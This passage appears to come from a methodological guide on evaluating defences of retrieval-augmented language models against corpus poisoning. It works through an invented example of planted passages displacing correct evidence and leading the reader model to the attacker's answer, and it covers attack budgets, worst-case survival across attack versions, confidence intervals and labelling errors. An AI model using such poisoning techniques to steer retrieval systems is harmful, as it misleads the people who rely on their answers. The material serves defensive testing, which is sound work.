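If a defence stops nine attempts in ten and the attempts are independent, an attacker has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and an 88% chance in twenty. Real attempts are not independent. Successive versions of a passage tend to fail for the same reason, which lowers these chances, but an attacker who learns from each failure can raise them.

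An experimenter should fix the attacker's number of queries in advance and report results at several points, such as after 1, 10 and 100 queries. Each result should include evidence survival as well as attack success, because a revised passage may succeed by ranking higher and pushing out the evidence, or by changing the model's answer while the evidence is still in its context. The experimenter should also report how often the system updates its index. An attacker cannot test a revised passage until the system indexes it, so weekly updates would allow about ten attempts in ten weeks, regardless of the number of queries.

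## A full measurement worked through with numbers

One experiment can collect the evidence needed for all four views if it saves enough data as it runs. The example below is invented, and its numbers serve only to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

A developer's system retrieves 50 passages, reranks them, keeps the best ten, and filters those before the reader answers. The developer takes 200 questions, plants five passages for each, and runs every question on the clean corpus, on the poisoned corpus, and with no passages at all.

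### What to save for each question

For the carol question, the record might look like this:

| | Clean corpus | Poisoned corpus |
|---|---|---|
| After retrieval (50 passages) | Dix passage 3rd, none planted | Dix passage 8th, 5 planted |
| After reranking (10 passages) | Dix passage 2nd, none planted | Dix passage 7th, 5 planted |
| After filtering | Dix passage kept, none planted | Dix passage kept, 2 planted |
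| Answer | Dix | Newton |

With no passages, the reader answers "I don't know". So the evidence survived, the reader had no answer of its own to fall back on, and it followed the planted text. The full log should hold:

- an identifier for the question, the right answer or answers, the attacker's answer, and every set of passages that would be enough to answer it
- the passages kept after each stage, in order, with the correct and planted ones marked
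- the exact text that the reader received
- the whole answer, scored as correct, the attacker's, an abstention, another answer or unfinished
- the same entries for the clean run, plus the closed-book answer
- the attack version, the poison budget, the number of earlier queries, the random seeds, and the versions of the models and the index

The developer can use the stage records for the retrieval view and the answers for the end-to-end view. For the reading view, the developer can use the saved text to rerun the reader on chosen passages. If the defence has a certificate, the count of planted passages shows whether the attack stayed within the certificate's limits.

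The identifier matters because almost every comparison is between runs of the same question. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) uses an identifier to match each answer produced with retrieved text to the answers produced for the same question with no evidence and with ideal evidence.

### Evidence lost at each stage

On the clean corpus, 150 of the 200 questions have correct evidence in the final context. These are the counts for the same 150 under attack:

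| | Questions with evidence | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Clean context | 150 | |
| After retrieval | 147 | 98.0% |
| After reranking | 120 | 81.6% |
| After filtering | 105 | 87.5% |

The evidence survival rate is the product of the three stage rates:

$$\frac{147}{150}\times\frac{120}{147}\times\frac{105}{120}=\frac{105}{150}=70\%$$

Measuring only the retriever's output would give an evidence survival rate of 98%. Five planted passages in a list of 50 can push out only evidence that ranked between 46th and 50th, so nearly all the losses occur later, when the reranker cuts the list to ten. On the clean corpus, all 150 questions kept their evidence through every stage, so none of these losses would have occurred without the planted passages.

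Multiplying the stage rates works because evidence lost at one stage does not return later. If the filter replaces deleted passages with lower-ranked ones, some evidence may return, and a stage rate can exceed 100%. The overall rate is still the final count divided by 150.

A stage rate also describes only the questions that reach that stage. The filter never received the evidence for the 27 questions that the reranker lost, and it might discard that evidence more often than it did for the other questions. Survival with a perfect reranker could therefore be lower than the 86% given by multiplying the stage rates (98% of 87.5%).

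### How certain is the 70%?

Another 150 questions would give a slightly different figure. The usual textbook interval for a percentage behaves badly in small tests. For the retrieval stage it runs from 95.8% to 100.2%, which is impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that textbook intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. If evidence survives on $x$ of $n$ questions, the Wilson interval is

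$$\frac{1}{n+z^2}\left(x+\frac{z^2}{2}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{x(n-x)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}}\right)$$

where $z=1.96$ for 95%. With $x=105$ and $n=150$, it runs from 62.2% to 76.8%. The intervals for the reranker (74.6% to 87.1%) and the filter (80.4% to 92.3%) overlap a good deal, so the developer can't be confident that the reranker loses a larger share of what reaches it.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, which they are not if several are about the same article or if groups of questions share planted passages, as in the tests by Dahal and Xiong. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of strategic reasoning, repeated trials shared a prompt, and intervals that allowed for this dependence were typically about four times as wide as Wilson intervals. Bowyer and colleagues found that, for grouped questions in small tests,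 only a Bayesian model that represents the groups gave reliable intervals.

### Dividing the lost answers between retrieval and reading

On the clean corpus, the reader answers 135 of the 150 questions correctly (90%). Under attack it answers 72:

| | Questions | Right answers under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence survived | 105 | 63 (60%) |
| Evidence lost | 45 | 9 (20%) |
| All | 150 | 72 (48%) |

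The attack costs 63 right answers (135 minus 72, which only by coincidence matches the 63 in the table). To divide them, suppose for the moment that the two groups of questions are equally hard. Both would then score 90% on the clean corpus, and both would score 60% with evidence and poison together. The loss has three parts:

- Reading accounts for $105\times(0.9-0.6)=31.5$ answers, because the evidence was there and the reader failed to use it.
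- Missing evidence accounts for $45\times(0.6-0.2)=18$, which the system would win back if the evidence returned and the poison stayed.
- The other $45\times(0.9-0.6)=13.5$ need both repairs, since the reader would still get these wrong with the evidence restored.

Repairing every stage before the reader recovers 18 of the 63 answers if the reader stays as it is, but 31.5 if the reader has already been repaired, so there is no single "retrieval share". A report should give all three parts, or at least the assumed order of repairs.

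We can test half of the assumption with the log. Suppose it shows that the reader was right on the clean corpus for 99 of the 105 questions in the first group and 36 of the 45 in the second. Then the second group was already harder without the poisoned passages, and the net losses are 36 answers in the first group and 27 in the second, instead of 31.5 in each.

The other half needs an experiment, because logs can't show how the reader would have answered with evidence it never received. The developer takes the 45 saved contexts, replaces one neutral passage in each with the missing evidence, leaves the planted passages alone and runs the reader again. If it gets 27 right, the estimate of 18 recovered answers holds. If it gets only 12 right, restoring the evidence recovered three answers, and most of the gap between 60% and 20% came from differences in the questions. A control run should replace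 the neutral passage with another neutral one, to check that the swap itself changes little.

Banerjee and colleagues gave readers the same chunks in two orders and got more right answers with the reranker's order. The developer should therefore also try the restored passage in more than one position. Otherwise, they could attribute to the evidence an effect that comes partly from its position.

Every percentage should also come with its denominator. The 63 right answers with surviving evidence are 60% of 105 questions, 42% of 150 and 31.5% of 200. *RAGuard*, the layered defence from 2026, measures recall over all 1,000 questions, but attack success only over those where the system retrieved a poisoned document. There were 33 such questions at the lowest level of poisoning and 190 at the highest, so its success rates at different levels are calculated on different sets of questions.

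### When the attacker can choose among versions

The attack so far is one version. The developer now writes two more, for example one that avoids copying the question and one that varies the wording between passages, and runs all three on the same questions with the same budget:

| Attack version | Questions with surviving evidence | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 70% |
| 2 | 90 | 60% |
| 3 | 84 | 56% |
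| Average of the three | 93 | 62% |
| Evidence survives every version | 54 | 36% |

The average of 62% describes an attacker who picks a version at random. One who has to use the same version for every question would pick the third, which leaves 56%. But an attacker who can rehearse on a copy of the system, or see its answers, may use a different version for each question. Evidence is safe from that attacker only if it survives all three:

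$$\text{worst-case survival}=\frac{1}{150}\sum_q \min_a H_q(D\cup A_a)=\frac{54}{150}=36\%$$

Here the sum covers the 150 questions, $A_a$ is the set of passages that version $a$ plants, and the Wilson interval is 29% to 44%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide mainly to testing image classifiers, also recommends taking the worst result for each example before averaging. This calculation gives a single figure for comparing two defences when one does better against attack X and the other against attack Y.

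The 36% depends on how many of the same questions the versions defeat. About 84 questions would survive if the versions were near-copies, and about 35 if they worked independently. Testing three variations on one idea can therefore give a reassuring result simply because they defeat mostly the same questions.

Worst-case survival also depends on how many versions the developer tried. A fourth version can only lower the figure or leave it unchanged. If it removed the evidence for nine of the remaining 54 questions, worst-case survival would be 30%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) makes the same point about repeated attempts, which raise the success rate even if no single attempt gets better. For attacks that work in steps, the 2019 guide suggests doubling the number of steps and checking that success does not rise. A developer can similarly double the number of versions, and if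 survival keeps falling, the original search included too few.

The score of a defence tested against three versions therefore measures something different from the score of one tested against ten. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens this sort of mismatch to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, which would be unfair however many patients took part.

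Taking the worst of several results also magnifies the effect of labelling mistakes. If a labeller wrongly marks evidence as missing in 2% of contexts, independently each time, then almost 6% of questions whose evidence always survives will seem to lose it under at least one of three versions. The contexts that decide the result are therefore worth rereading.

A certificate like RobustRAG's can set a lower limit on accuracy under attack, which attack tests cannot do. Suppose the system answers 30 of the 150 questions correctly under all three versions, and a certificate guarantees 18 of those answers. If the three versions stayed within the certificate's limits, accuracy on these questions against the worst attack within those limits is between 12% (18 of 150) and 20% (30 of 150).

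### Labels that decide what counts as evidence

The 45 questions with "lost" evidence have lost their labelled evidence, but an unlabelled passage may still give the answer. In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) had language models read contexts from a conversational search benchmark that held none of the labelled passages. The answer was still present in 28% of these contexts with the weakest of four retrievers and in 72% with the strongest. Given such contexts from the three retrievers they checked, one reader answered 62% to 67% of the questions correctly, compared with only about 1% of the same questions without documents, so the passages were useful.

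If 15 of the 45 contexts were like this, survival in the example would be 80% instead of 70%. Some of the nine right answers counted as "without evidence" would have had evidence, and some of the 50 excluded questions might belong in the test. The error also grows as the retriever improves, so it could distort a comparison between two systems.

The opposite error is to count a passage that is merely on topic. Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee (2026), in *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG*, had GPT-4.1 check whether passages labelled relevant help to answer the question. It accepted 63.4% of them on SciFact but only 18.6% on NFCorpus, the two collections used in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*. The survival rates for NFCorpus may therefore include many passages that don't help to answer the question. The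 18.6% is probably too low, however, because on another collection human annotators found useful evidence in most of a small sample of passages that GPT-4.1 and two other judges had all rejected.

Kochergin and Konovalov advise labelling each retrieved context by its content, using judges from more than one model family, and testing each judge on contexts taken from other conversations. Four small judges accepted 7% to 31% of these mismatched contexts. In a poisoning test, the developer should also delete the planted passages before the judge reads the context, because the judge could otherwise count a planted passage that mentions the right answer as evidence.

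Some questions need several passages. If any one of them counted as enough, the 105 in the example might become 125, and survival would rise to 83% with no change in the system.

### Seeds, held-out questions and paired intervals

A reader that samples its words can give different answers from the same context. Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable, but a single seed may give an unusually good score. The developer should therefore run the clean condition at least twice with different seeds. If the two runs disagree on six questions, a six-question difference between two defences could easily be due to chance. Ghosh and colleagues similarly accounted for chance when they tested a filter by comparing it with 20 matched random removals per topic, publishing the seeds and averaging the results.

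The attacker and defender should both tune on questions that are not in the final test. A filter threshold chosen on these 150 questions will work better on them than on new ones, and so will attack wording chosen on them. The 2019 guide also warns against testing a defence only with the attack its designers used to build it, so the test should include at least one attack version that they did not use.

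When two versions are tested on the same questions, the interval for their difference should use the pairing. Suppose that evidence survives both version 1 and version 2 on 75 questions, only version 1 on 30, only version 2 on 15, and neither on 30. Survival is then ten points higher for version 1. An interval that treats the two runs as separate samples goes from −0.7 to 20.7 points, so it includes zero, and the versions may be equally strong. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the Bonett-Price interval for paired yes-or-no results, based on simulations with 15 to 100 questions. Here that interval goes from 1.2 to 18.6 points, which excludes zero. It is narrower because it takes into account that the versions had the same result on 105 questions.

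All these intervals assume that the labels are correct. Arawjo found that statistical tests on a language model's raw judgements can produce false findings even when the judge agrees closely with humans. Having people label a random sample makes it possible to estimate the judge's error and correct its overall figure. In the simplest form, if the judge finds evidence in 70% of all contexts, and its rate on the human-labelled sample is five points higher than the human rate, the corrected estimate is 65%. The interval must also be wider, because the correction is estimated from a small sample.

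After correcting the labels, a developer still has to decide what counts as a good answer. Ghosh and colleagues scored the same answers with two model judges, and the filter improved the answers according to one judge's scores but had no effect according to the other's. A developer should therefore choose the scoring rule before seeing the results, and report a second judge's scores for the same saved answers.
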